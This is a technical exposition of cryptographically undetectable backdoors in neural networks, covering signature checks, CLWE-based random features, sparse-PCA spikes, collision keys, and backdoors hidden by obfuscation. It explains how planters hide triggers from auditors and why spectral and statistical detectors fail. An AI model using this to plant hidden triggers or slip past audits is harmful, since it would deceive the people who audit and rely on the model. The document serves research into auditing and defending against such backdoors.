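The signature check doesn't affect ordinary accuracy because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but it adds running time. A signature in the common Ed25519 scheme is 512 bits long and fits into a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into the ImageNet images. Reading a Dilithium2 signature out of an image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image with ResNet-18. The relative delay is smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel processing to reduce it. The undetectability theorem covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't rule out detection by an auditor who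 measures running time.

Ngo and colleagues describe their backdoor as non-replicable, but it appears to be replicable. The attacker signs a text of their choice and the image's true label, and nothing ties this message to the image itself. Someone who captured one triggered image could copy all its lowest-order bits onto another image of the same size, and the signature would still be valid. The 2022 construction avoids this by signing the rest of the input.

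Ngo and colleagues put the same mechanism to an honest use, as a watermark that lets an owner prove a copied model is theirs. On 100 marked images, a watermarked CIFAR-10 model gave the owner's prearranged labels every time with valid signatures and 14 percent of the time without them. If an auditor finds a signature check in a model, the publisher may therefore say it is only a watermark.

Van Harskamp built the backdoor into TinyBERT, a small text model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The trigger is an RSA signature, added as 256 extra characters at the end of the input. A person reading the input would notice the signature, but an automated test of the model's answers would not find the backdoor. The backdoored model took 0.46 seconds on a small batch of sentence pairs and the clean one took 0.49, so the signature check added no measurable delay. Other researchers have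 since put cryptographic checks into larger language models.

A publisher who releases only weights for a standard architecture cannot include extra Python code, so van Harskamp also tried to make the check look like part of the network. This version uses a signature scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose verification, like a neural network's computation, is mostly matrix multiplication. The batch now took 3.24 seconds, including 2.22 for a hash function that van Harskamp had also rewritten as a network. In the published design for that hash function, certain values drove the output to zero, which made it easy to find two messages with the same hash. A signature on one such message is also valid for the other, so an observer could have captured a signature and reused it. Van Harskamp excluded the bad values, but the repaired function has not been proved secure, and without a secure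 hash the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

Goldwasser and colleagues designed their own disguise, a signature check based on lattice problems that fits into four layers of a network. They could not prove that it would go undetected by an auditor who reads the weights. Collins and colleagues point out that such a proof would have to cover every parameter released by whoever plants the backdoor.

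## Backdoors hidden in random weights

A planter who wants to hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads every weight needs weights that honest training could just as well have produced. Random weights are useful for this because an auditor has no reason to expect one random number rather than another. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about hiding backdoors this way, both for networks whose first layer is random. In both, the planter changes only how the training program draws its random numbers.

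### Learning over random features

Training normally adjusts every layer of a network. In random-feature learning, the first layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. The best-known version is Random Fourier Features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. For inputs with d numbers, it works as follows.

1. Draw m vectors g₁, …, gₘ, each made of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). For each vector, also draw a phase bᵢ evenly between 0 and 1.
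2. Turn an input x into m features, the i-th being cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)). The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
3. Use labelled examples to choose one weight wᵢ for each feature, by any method for training linear classifiers.

The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn gives +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one.

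The random layer gives similar features to nearby inputs. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the correlation between their features is about exp(−2π²r²), which is 0.82 at r = 0.1 and less than 0.01 at r = 0.5. The classifier therefore gives related answers only to inputs a fraction of a unit apart, and users scale their data to suit. The method became popular because a weighted sum is faster to compute than a comparison with every training example.

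### Gaussian vectors with a hidden direction

The planter needs vectors that look like honest draws of gᵢ but share a secret, and lattice cryptography provides them. In the learning with errors problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, the solver must find a secret vector from many linear equations in modular arithmetic, each slightly wrong. No efficient method is known for doing this, although Gaussian elimination would find the secret if the equations were exact.

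Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers in these equations with real ones. Their problem, CLWE for short, has a secret direction s, which is a vector of length 1 in n dimensions. Each sample consists of a standard normal vector y and the number

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where γ is a fixed scale, e is a small random error of width β, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The solver must tell such samples from ones in which z is a random number unrelated to y.

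If we keep only the vectors y for which z is close to 0, they lie near parallel sheets perpendicular to s, about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes. Seen edge-on, the points form clear stripes. From almost any other angle they look like an ordinary round cloud, and in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many angles to try.

Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√n and γ/β grows no faster than a power of n, an efficient way to tell pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in any lattice. CLWE is therefore hard on average if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) removed the need for quantum computers in the argument by reducing the ordinary learning with errors problem directly to CLWE.

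The error e is essential because it gives the pancakes their thickness. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) proves that if the pancakes have no thickness, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL exactly recovers the hidden direction, which is the backdoor key, from d + 1 samples in d dimensions.

### Flipping every feature at once

Goldwasser and colleagues use vectors for which z is close to ½ instead of 0, which are just as hard to recognise. The backdoor key bk is the secret direction stretched to length γ. For every row gᵢ of the first layer,

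⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ ≈ kᵢ + ½,

where kᵢ is a whole number that differs from row to row. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds bk to the input. The i-th feature becomes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2πkᵢ + π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

because whole turns leave a cosine unchanged and a half turn reverses its sign. Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, so the feature is cos 36°, or 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6, and the new feature is cos 1,296°, which is −0.81.

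Since every feature reverses, the weighted total reverses too, whatever weights the last layer has. The planter can therefore run the prescribed training honestly on the prescribed data. Even if a client demanded a cryptographic proof of this, the backdoor would remain unless the client also certified the source of the random numbers.

The products are only approximately half-integers, so each feature reverses with a small error. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the classifier's total is never extremely close to zero, and make the errors too small to change its sign. This assumption is needed only to make the backdoor work on every input, not to make it undetectable.

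A key that changed every number in an input would be easy to notice, so the planter hides the pancakes in a random subset of the coordinates and fills the rest with normally distributed numbers. For inputs with 10,000 numbers, the key could change only 100 of them and have length 2√100 = 20. But the lattice problem that protects the key would then have 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. If the planter shrank the subset to ten, an auditor who guessed the right coordinates could easily solve the ten-dimensional problem.

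The proof of undetectability is a reduction of the kind described earlier. When the last layer is trained honestly, using ordinary vectors as the random weights produces exactly the clean model, and using pancake vectors produces exactly the backdoored one. An efficient detector would therefore solve CLWE.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present a variant in which each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is close to a whole number. Adding the key then shifts every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of periods, which barely changes its value, so the model gives x and x + bk the same answer however different they are. Someone could use this variant to make a lender's model ignore one particular combination of changes to an application.

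### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

The second theorem concerns a network that uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The first layer is again random. The classifier averages its m units and compares the average with a threshold τ, which is the only number that training sets:

h(x) = sgn( (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) − τ ).

The planter draws each gᵢ from a distribution that is ordinary except along a secret direction ν, where the variance is 1 + θ instead of 1. The direction is sparse, meaning that only k of its d entries are nonzero. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input, where λ is a chosen length. The values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ then spread more widely, and because the ReLU units discard the negative half, the average of what remains rises.

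For an input of length 1, the average in an honest network is about 0.40, so a useful threshold has to be near that value. With θ = 0.3 and λ = 4, the average rises to about 1.9, and the classifier outputs +1. This backdoor can change an output from −1 to +1 but not the reverse.

Deciding whether a set of vectors has such a spike is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Its hardness rests on that of another problem, planted clique. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have at most about 27 members. Suppose 60 people picked at random are then all made friends with one another. A search through all groups would reveal the 60, but no known efficient method does so reliably when the planted group is much smaller than the square root of the population,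 here 100. Researchers have shown that, for suitable settings, an efficient detector for sparse PCA could be used to find such groups.

This is weaker support than the first construction has, because CLWE is hard if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, whereas the hardness of planted clique is a conjecture about typical random graphs. The resulting guarantee is also weaker. Choudhary and colleagues, who extend the sparse PCA idea to deep image classifiers, assume only that an efficient test's advantage tends to zero, not that it is negligible.

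Adding up the squares of the weights shows why the assumption can't give a stronger guarantee. In a first layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the total for honest weights averages 100,000,000 and typically varies by about 14,000. A spike with θ = 0.3 adds 3,000, so a test that flags high totals has an advantage of about 0.08. If θ stayed at 0.3 while rows and columns grew together, the advantage would never fall. Goldwasser and colleagues state their lemma for a bounded θ, but by this calculation θ must also shrink as the network grows, and the test's advantage then falls only in proportion to θ.

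### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually much. They compute the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, and examine its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its main directions. An honestly generated first layer has a true variance of 1 in every direction, so a direction that stood out would be suspicious.

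The pancakes' variance along the hidden direction is almost exactly that of a smooth bell curve, because their sheets are closely spaced and the number of vectors on each follows the bell curve. Bruna and colleagues calculated the difference as about γ²·exp(−πγ²) in their units, which is around 10⁻⁵⁴³ for 100 hidden dimensions and γ = 20. The random error in a variance estimate from m rows shrinks only as 1/√m, so the auditor would need more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows to detect the difference. The test becomes feasible when γ is much smaller, which is why the hardness proof requires closely spaced sheets.

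The ReLU network's spike raises the variance, but ordinary sampling noise hides the increase. When a matrix has as many rows as columns, random weights without a backdoor have a measured variance of nearly 4 in some directions, so a direction with a true variance of 1.3 doesn't stand out.

Bruna and colleagues also proved, without any hardness assumption, that any method working only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many averages, or exponentially precise ones, to recognise the pancakes. This covers a great many statistical techniques, but not LLL, which works with exact combinations of individual vectors. An algorithm of this kind breaks the noiseless problem, so the failure of statistical tests should not be treated as evidence that no test can succeed. That claim depends on the lattice assumption.

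### One captured trigger

An observer who recovers the key from a captured trigger by subtraction can use it to make new triggers and to check the model for the backdoor. The check is to compute ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every row. In an honest model with 1,200 rows, about 240 of these products would fall within 0.1 of a half-integer. If nearly all 1,200 do, someone planted the pattern, because nobody could choose a few dozen numbers afterwards to satisfy 1,200 independent conditions. A single captured trigger can therefore let anybody verify a backdoor that no efficient audit would have found.

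An investigator may not even need a matched pair. Collins and colleagues point out that the key holder adds the same offset every time, so the offset might show up as a recurring pattern in a log of inputs. The undetectability theorem covers the model, not records of its use.

Both theorems also require that training never change the first layer. In most networks, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that reduces a model's errors, changes every layer. For a key with 100 nonzero entries and length 20, if later training moved each first-layer weight by a random amount of about 0.02, or 2 percent of its typical size, each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ would shift by about 0.4. That is most of a half turn, so the features would no longer reverse together. Real training does not move weights at random, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept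 and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive further training.

### The 2026 implementation

Collins and colleagues, from a US National Security Agency laboratory and Old Dominion University, implemented and tested the Fourier construction. Their main model took inputs of 64 numbers, with the key confined to 10 of them, and had 1,200 random features. They trained its last layer on 6,000 examples. The model classified 68.8 percent of test inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model.

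At first the real key reversed only 86.9 percent of answers, because a loose tolerance let each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ stray up to 0.1 from a half-integer. The theorem requires the combined error across all features to be smaller than the classifier's margin, and with this tolerance the bound on that error was 3.5, far too large. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised the rate to 99.8 percent. A random false key reversed about 49 percent of answers at either tolerance.

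Six statistical comparisons with a clean model found no significant difference. Three tested whether the first-layer weights followed a normal distribution and whether any eigenvalue of their covariance stood out. The other three compared the models' outputs. Collins and colleagues then varied the model's size, using up to 128 inputs with up to 40 of them in the key, and again found no significant difference in the weights or outputs.

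These results confirm that the mechanism works in ordinary code, but they are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. Collins and colleagues tried to check that their tests were sensitive enough by running them on two clean models, where again nothing was significant. This measures false alarms but cannot show that the tests would catch a real backdoor. A better check would be to plant a deliberately crude backdoor and see whether the tests detect it.

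The main model is also too small for the lattice assumption to protect it. There are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 64. The right choice leaves roughly a ten-dimensional lattice problem, which a computer can solve quickly, so a determined auditor with a large cluster should be able to find the key. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that the results are not evidence of cryptographic security at those sizes. They also did not test auditors who adapt their queries to earlier answers, or whether the backdoor survives further training.

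### What the key is worth

A backdoor is useful to its planter only if it lets them do something that other people can't. Bogdanov and colleagues, whose own construction is hidden even from unlimited computation, measure this by a backdoor's strength. For a backdoor that flips answers, strength is naturally defined as the smallest input change that an efficient outsider needs, divided by the change that the key holder needs. A strength above 1 means that the key gives an advantage. They report that the CLWE backdoor's strength is below 1, so someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

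The similarity formula suggests why. At a distance of half a unit, the features of two inputs are almost unrelated, so moving an input that far in a random direction is nearly the same as drawing a new answer, which differs from the old one about half the time. An outsider who tries ten random directions will fail on only about one input in a thousand, and each attempt takes a single run of the model. The key has length 2√d, where d is the number of coordinates it uses. In the main model of Collins and colleagues, that length is 6.3, more than twelve times the distance an outsider needs. Their false keys already changed answers without the real key, reversing 49 percent of them.

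The key's length makes it inferior to a random nudge, but the planter cannot shorten it enough to fix this without exposing it to spectral tests. A key of length 0.5 would put the sheets so far apart that the variance along the hidden direction would be about 14 percent too high, which a covariance test could detect from a moderate number of rows.

The ReLU backdoor appears to have a similar problem. In an honest network of that design, the average of the units depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. In the earlier example, adding 4ν to an input of length 1 raised the average to about 1.9. Multiplying the input by 5 is a change of the same size, needs no key, and raises the average to about 2.0.

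The undetectability theorems remain valid, but the threat they describe becomes much smaller. If the bank's classifier used Random Fourier Features in this way, Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" service would have little to sell, because any applicant with a copy of the model could find a smaller change themselves. The key is still somewhat useful when the model is private, because its holder can prepare a trigger without querying the model and use the same offset on nearly every application. An outsider has to query the model and risks being noticed. This advantage mostly disappears once the weights are released.

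The bank's main problem would then be the training method. Because the backdoor is white-box undetectable, any efficient method the outsider uses to fool the classifier must work about equally well on honestly trained models. Replacing Snoogle with an honest firm would remove the planted key but leave the classifier about as easy for the outsider to fool.

This also weakens the earlier argument that a dishonest trainer could imitate the output of a perfectly robust training method. The argument holds for any robust method that has an undetectable backdoor, but the Fourier construction isn't an example, because its honest models also aren't robust at the distances its key covers.

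## Backdoors hidden even from unlimited computation

The Fourier backdoor is hard to detect but gives its planter little advantage, because an outsider can fool the model with a smaller change than the key needs. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor whose key provably gives its holder an advantage over every efficient outsider. It is also statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling a backdoored model from a clean one. Given an input, the key lets its holder find a second one that gets almost the same output, whereas the Fourier key changes the model's answer.

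### Colliding inputs

The adversarial examples discussed so far are sensitivity-based, meaning that a change too small to matter alters the model's output. An invariance-based adversarial example is a change that does matter but leaves the output the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined it using an oracle, a judge who always knows the true class. The oracle puts two inputs in different classes, but the model gives the same output for both. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that hardening a model against sensitivity-based attacks makes it worse on invariance-based ones. They also made small changes to images that led human judges to put them in another class but provably could not alter a model's answer.

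Bogdanov and colleagues do without the oracle. Two different inputs x and x′ are a δ-colliding pair when the distance between M(x) and M(x′) is at most δ, where M(x) is the list of numbers the model outputs for x. This definition also covers harmless pairs, such as a photograph of a boot and the same photograph with faint noise added. Both show a boot, so a model that ignores the noise has made no mistake.

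Collisions also matter little for a yes-or-no classifier like the bank's, which gives the same answer to any two approved applications. They matter more for an embedding model, which turns each input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get nearby lists. If an office detects tampering by comparing the embedding of a submitted document with that of the stored original, someone who could make collisions could submit an altered document and pass the check.

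### Three constraints on the model

The theorem covers feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its results to the next, under three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Its entries are independent standard normal numbers, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers are together bi-Lipschitz. If two of their inputs are a distance r apart, the outputs are at least αr and at most βr apart, for some fixed positive α and β.
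3. The model's inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers have good reason to use a first layer of this kind, because a random matrix can shorten long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them (Johnson and Lindenstrauss, 1984). But this guarantee holds only for points chosen without looking at the matrix. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies how badly someone who can see the matrix could break the guarantee, and the backdoor builds on its results.

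Any matrix with more columns than rows sends some nonzero vectors to zero, and these can be found with school algebra. If the model accepted fractions, anyone could add such a vector to an input and get a perfect collision. If inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, an outsider has to round the vector, and the matrix no longer sends the rounded vector to zero.

In the second constraint, the upper limit β ensures that a near-collision in the first layer remains one at the output. The lower limit α prevents an outsider from finding an easier collision in a later layer. It also rules out ordinary ReLU units and any later layer that shortens its input. Leaky ReLU units are acceptable because they multiply negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero.

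### Planting the key

The planter changes only how the program draws the first layer:

1. Toss n fair coins to get a list z of +1s and −1s. This is the key.
2. For each row of A, draw a tiny number b between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is about 2^(−n/m).
3. Draw the row from the usual normal distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is exactly b.

The planter then trains the other layers honestly. To activate the backdoor, the key holder submits x + z instead of x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers as they would for x. The key holder can also add 50z, which changes the input much more and makes the gap between the outputs at most about 50 times larger.

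Although the theorem doesn't state it, the planter can't choose which meaningful changes the model will ignore. Because z comes from coin tosses, it moves each field of a loan application up or down at random. A planter might prefer a z that lowers every debt and raises every income, but an auditor could guess such a z and test it with a single matrix multiplication.

### Counting solutions

A list x of +1s and −1s is a solution of A if every entry of Ax lies between −κ√n and κ√n. Honest random matrices have solutions too. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, with κ at twice 2^(−100), an honest matrix has about 10²⁰ solutions on average, out of 2^10,000 possible lists.

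The planter picks a list first and then a matrix that it solves. A matrix with many solutions can come up through any of them, so it comes up more often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the probability density of a planted matrix is the honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where N(A) is the number of solutions of A and E[N] is the average over honest matrices. If a matrix has 10 percent more solutions than average, the planter is 10 percent more likely than an honest trainer to produce it. The total variation distance between planted and honest matrices is therefore

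½ · E| N(A)/E[N] − 1 |,

which is half the average relative deviation in the number of solutions. If every matrix had equally many, as happens in some cryptographic hash functions, the distance would be zero.

Comparing two random lists shows how much the number of solutions, N, varies. Let ρ be the share of positions where the lists agree minus the share where they differ. Its size is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 here. If one list satisfies the condition for a given row, the other's chance of satisfying it rises by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.00005. Over 100 rows, these factors multiply to about 1.005. The average of N² is then about 1.005 times the square of the average of N, so N typically differs from its average by about 7 percent.

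In general the typical deviation is about √(m/2n), so the distance is of order √(m/n). The proof has to cover every pair of lists and adds a logarithmic factor. Most of the variation comes from the enormous number of pairs that are almost unrelated. Nearly identical pairs contribute almost nothing because there are so few of them.

### Is a distance of 0.1 small?

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the more exact calculation above gives about 0.03. The sum-of-squares test also reaches about 0.03, so an auditor who could count every solution would do hardly better than one who adds up the squared weights.

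Both figures are large by the standards of cryptography, where designers aim for an advantage nearer 2^(−128), and the planter can't reduce them much. Bringing √(m/n) down to one in a million would take a trillion times as many columns as rows. Still, a publisher who releases only one model may accept a distance of this size, because the auditor can't pool evidence across models and a test this weak could never support an accusation.

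### The strength of the key

Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing two distances between outputs. The first is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs. The second is the largest distance that the key holder ever gets from a pair x and x + z. Strength is the first divided by the second, and the theorem puts it at no less than about

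2^(n/m) / ( √(nm) · β/α ),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the numerator is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, and √(nm) is 1,000. The strength is therefore of order 10²⁷ before the Lipschitz factor β/α. The lengths of the vectors that come out of the first layer show where this number comes from:

| Change to the input | Approximate length of A times the change |
|---|---|
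| A random list of +1s and −1s | 1,000 |
| The list found by a fast sign-choosing algorithm | 60 |
| One number raised by 1 | 10 |
| The least an efficient outsider can reach, if the lattice assumption holds | 1 |
| The key z | 10⁻²⁷ |

The sign-choosing algorithm from the 2025 paper goes through the columns of A one at a time and adds or subtracts each one, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The total's length levels off at about 0.63m, no matter how many columns follow.

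The Lipschitz factor can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. Vafa (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Backdoors in ML* that the construction has no hard limit on depth. But each layer of leaky ReLU units with slope 0.01 can multiply β/α by 100. At these sizes, ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to 10⁷, and fourteen would leave no guarantee. This is a worst case, and the real loss may be much smaller.

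### The lattice assumptions

The claim about outsiders rests on the hardness of lattice problems, and one proof uses the CLWE problem from the Fourier construction, whose samples pair a normal vector y with a number t = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1). Use n such vectors as the columns of A, and suppose that an outsider has a method for finding a list x of small whole numbers with Ax close to zero. Multiply each t by the matching entry of x and add up the results. The total is

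γ⟨Ax, s⟩ + (a small error) (mod 1),

which is close to a whole number because Ax is close to zero. If the t's were purely random, the total could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outsider's method would therefore solve CLWE. The argument needs x to consist of whole numbers, because "mod 1" doesn't survive multiplication by fractions.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved a similar result directly from the hardness of worst-case lattice problems. Under the same assumption, they showed that the best known efficient algorithms for finding lists of +1s and −1s are nearly optimal. Their proof requires polynomially more columns than rows, and they left open the case where rows and columns grow in proportion.

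An outsider who can't find collisions in honest matrices might still find them in planted ones. With a distance of 0.1, an outsider could in principle break one planted matrix in ten and no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues address this by measuring closeness with the Rényi divergence instead, which here is the logarithm of E[N²]/E[N]². They show that if an outsider finds collisions in planted matrices with probability p, the same method finds them in honest matrices with probability at least p²/1.005 at the sizes used here. So if the probability for honest matrices is negligible, p is negligible too.

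The number of rows also sets the dimension of the lattice problem. Existing programs can handle a hundred dimensions, so at m = 100 the proof offers little concrete protection, and outsiders might get below the 1 in the table. To have 1,000 rows at the same ratio, the planter would need a model that takes 100,000 numbers as input, about as many as in a colour image of 180 by 180 pixels.

### What rounding does to the key

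A strength of 10²⁷ requires 10,000 weights to cancel to about 28 decimal places. Bogdanov and colleagues assume as many bits of precision as the calculation needs, here roughly a hundred per weight. Publishers usually store weights in 8, 16 or 32 bits.

If the planter simply rounds the matrix to 32-bit weights, the length of Az rises from 10⁻²⁷ to about 0.00003, and the strength falls to about 40,000 before the Lipschitz factor. With 16-bit weights, the length is about 0.2 and the strength about 5. With 8-bit weights, the length is about 9, and the key is no better than raising one input number by 1.

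A planter who knows z could adjust some of the rounded weights to make the cancellation nearly exact again. But the computer also rounds while running the model. In 32-bit arithmetic, a running total in the tens of thousands, which is normal for pixel inputs, is accurate only to about a thousandth.

Plain rounding doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect, because an auditor with the exact weights could always round them first. The theorem does not cover weights that the planter adjusted afterwards.

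### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small working version with Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained an embedding model whose frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns. A penalty during training kept the later layers close to distance-preserving. They chose an embedding model because a classifier with ten outputs would have to compress its data in a later layer, which the second constraint forbids.

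The model is useful, since a linear classifier that reads its embeddings gets about 89 percent of test images right, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. To make the backdoor's effect larger, the researchers added a scaled-up z to the images. They first had to make the images greyer, because a pure black or white pixel can change in only one direction, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5 percent. In one example, the altered copy of an ankle boot lies much closer to the original in the embedding than another boot does.

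The demonstration confirms that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a layer of this shape. With only about three columns per row, the guaranteed strength is below 1 even before accounting for the Lipschitz factor. The distance bound √(m/n) is 0.57, and the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues left estimating the actual distance to later work.

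### Searching for collisions

In a second experiment they tested how well known algorithms compete with the key on a single layer of 100 columns. They planted z with κ at about 10⁻⁹ and tried three quick methods. One picks the shortest column, which amounts to changing a single input number. The second is the sign-choosing algorithm, and the third rounds a random vector that the matrix sends to zero. For the last two they kept the best of 100 runs. Lower scores mean a better collision:

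| Rows | Key | Shortest column | Sign-choosing | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key's advantage is a factor of at least a hundred million, but only because the planted κ is far smaller than the theorem allows. An honest matrix with 30 rows and 100 columns has solutions only down to a κ of about 0.1. An unlimited auditor could search all the lists, find one at 10⁻⁹ and know that somebody had planted it. With κ at 0.1, the key would score about 0.03 on the same scale, roughly four times better than the sign-choosing algorithm.

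Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme planting is statistically detectable. They suggest that it may still be computationally undetectable, because the only known tests that would expose it are inefficient, but nobody has proved this. If it is, a planter could have a very strong key and still hide the backdoor in practice in much smaller layers.

The known attack on extreme planting is the lattice algorithm LLL, which finds the key when κ is too small. In tests on matrices with up to 50 columns and 0.3 times as many rows, LLL failed once κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices, but this is weak reassurance because an auditor can run LLL at higher precision. Bogdanov and colleagues also did not test BKZ, a stronger method that Vafa and Vaikuntanathan list among the best known for lattice problems.

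A standard check found nothing abnormal in the distribution of the weights in each row of a planted matrix. The check was very unlikely to detect the backdoor, because it measures only the overall spread of values in a row, and the backdoor depends on how those values combine with z.

### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also propose an honest use for the key, which is that a trainer could keep z as proof of having made the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on the all-zero list and on z, and accepting if the outputs are close enough. The check doesn't require the weights, and under the lattice assumption nobody else can produce a list that passes, even after reading all the weights. The checker must also confirm that the list contains only whole numbers within the allowed range, because otherwise anyone who has read the weights could pass with a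 list that A sends to zero.

A trainer who reveals z can use the proof only once, since anyone who has seen z can repeat it. Revealing z also lets everyone make collisions for every input. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the trainer knows a valid z without disclosing it. Such proofs are often slow, but they expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

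The proof identifies whoever sampled the first layer, so if another company copied that frozen matrix and trained its own later layers on top, the original trainer's z would still pass. The proof also can't establish good intentions, because the same list of numbers serves as both the owner's mark and the malicious key.

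## Backdoors in obfuscated models

The white-box backdoors described so far all need a random first layer that training never changes. The signature backdoor works in any classifier, but anyone who reads the weights can see the signature check. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide such a check in any trained network by rewriting the finished model so that no one can make sense of it. The proof holds only if honest publishers rewrite their models in the same way.

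### Unreadable programs

Obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same job at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. Ideally the result would be a "virtual black box", whose code reveals nothing a reader couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method achieves this for every program. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof does not rule out.

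The definition concerns Boolean circuits, which are programs built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. The obfuscator is secure if, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions, iO(C₀) and iO(C₁), with more than a negligible advantage. For example, one circuit might apply a lending rule directly while the other reaches the same decisions by a roundabout route. Someone who receives an obfuscated copy of one of them cannot tell which it was.

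This promise is stronger than it looks, even though it compares only programs that already behave identically. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is also a best-possible one, according to the short history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). Roughly, if the obfuscated program reveals something, so does every other program of similar size with the same behaviour.

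If two programs agree on every input, queries cannot tell them apart, and with iO, neither can reading their obfuscated code. This guarantee doesn't directly cover a backdoored model and its clean version, because they differ on triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with one that has the same check but no input that passes it.

### One extra step

Their honest publisher works as follows.

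1. Train a network f by any method. Its inputs and output are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Convert f to a Boolean circuit C that reads the first k binary digits of each input number.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network and release it.

Rounding in the second step changes the output by at most L/2^k, where L limits how fast f's output can change with its input. The fourth step is harder because a network of ReLU units is continuous, so it cannot exactly read the binary digits of a number that is close to a point where a digit flips. The converted network therefore runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n numbers and takes the median answer. The median is reliable because at least n + 2 of the copies avoid the flipping points.

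The dishonest publisher adds one step before the obfuscation, treating the leading digits of each input number as a message and the trailing digits as space for a trigger. The trigger consists of a secret seed and a digital signature on the message.

The seed goes into a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. The publisher draws a seed s\*, stores G(s\*) in the circuit next to the signature scheme's verification key vk, and keeps s\* and the signing key as the backdoor key. For a chosen output c, the new circuit computes

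C̃(x) = c if G(x's seed) = G(s\*) and Verify(vk, x's leading digits, x's signature) accepts, and C(x) otherwise.

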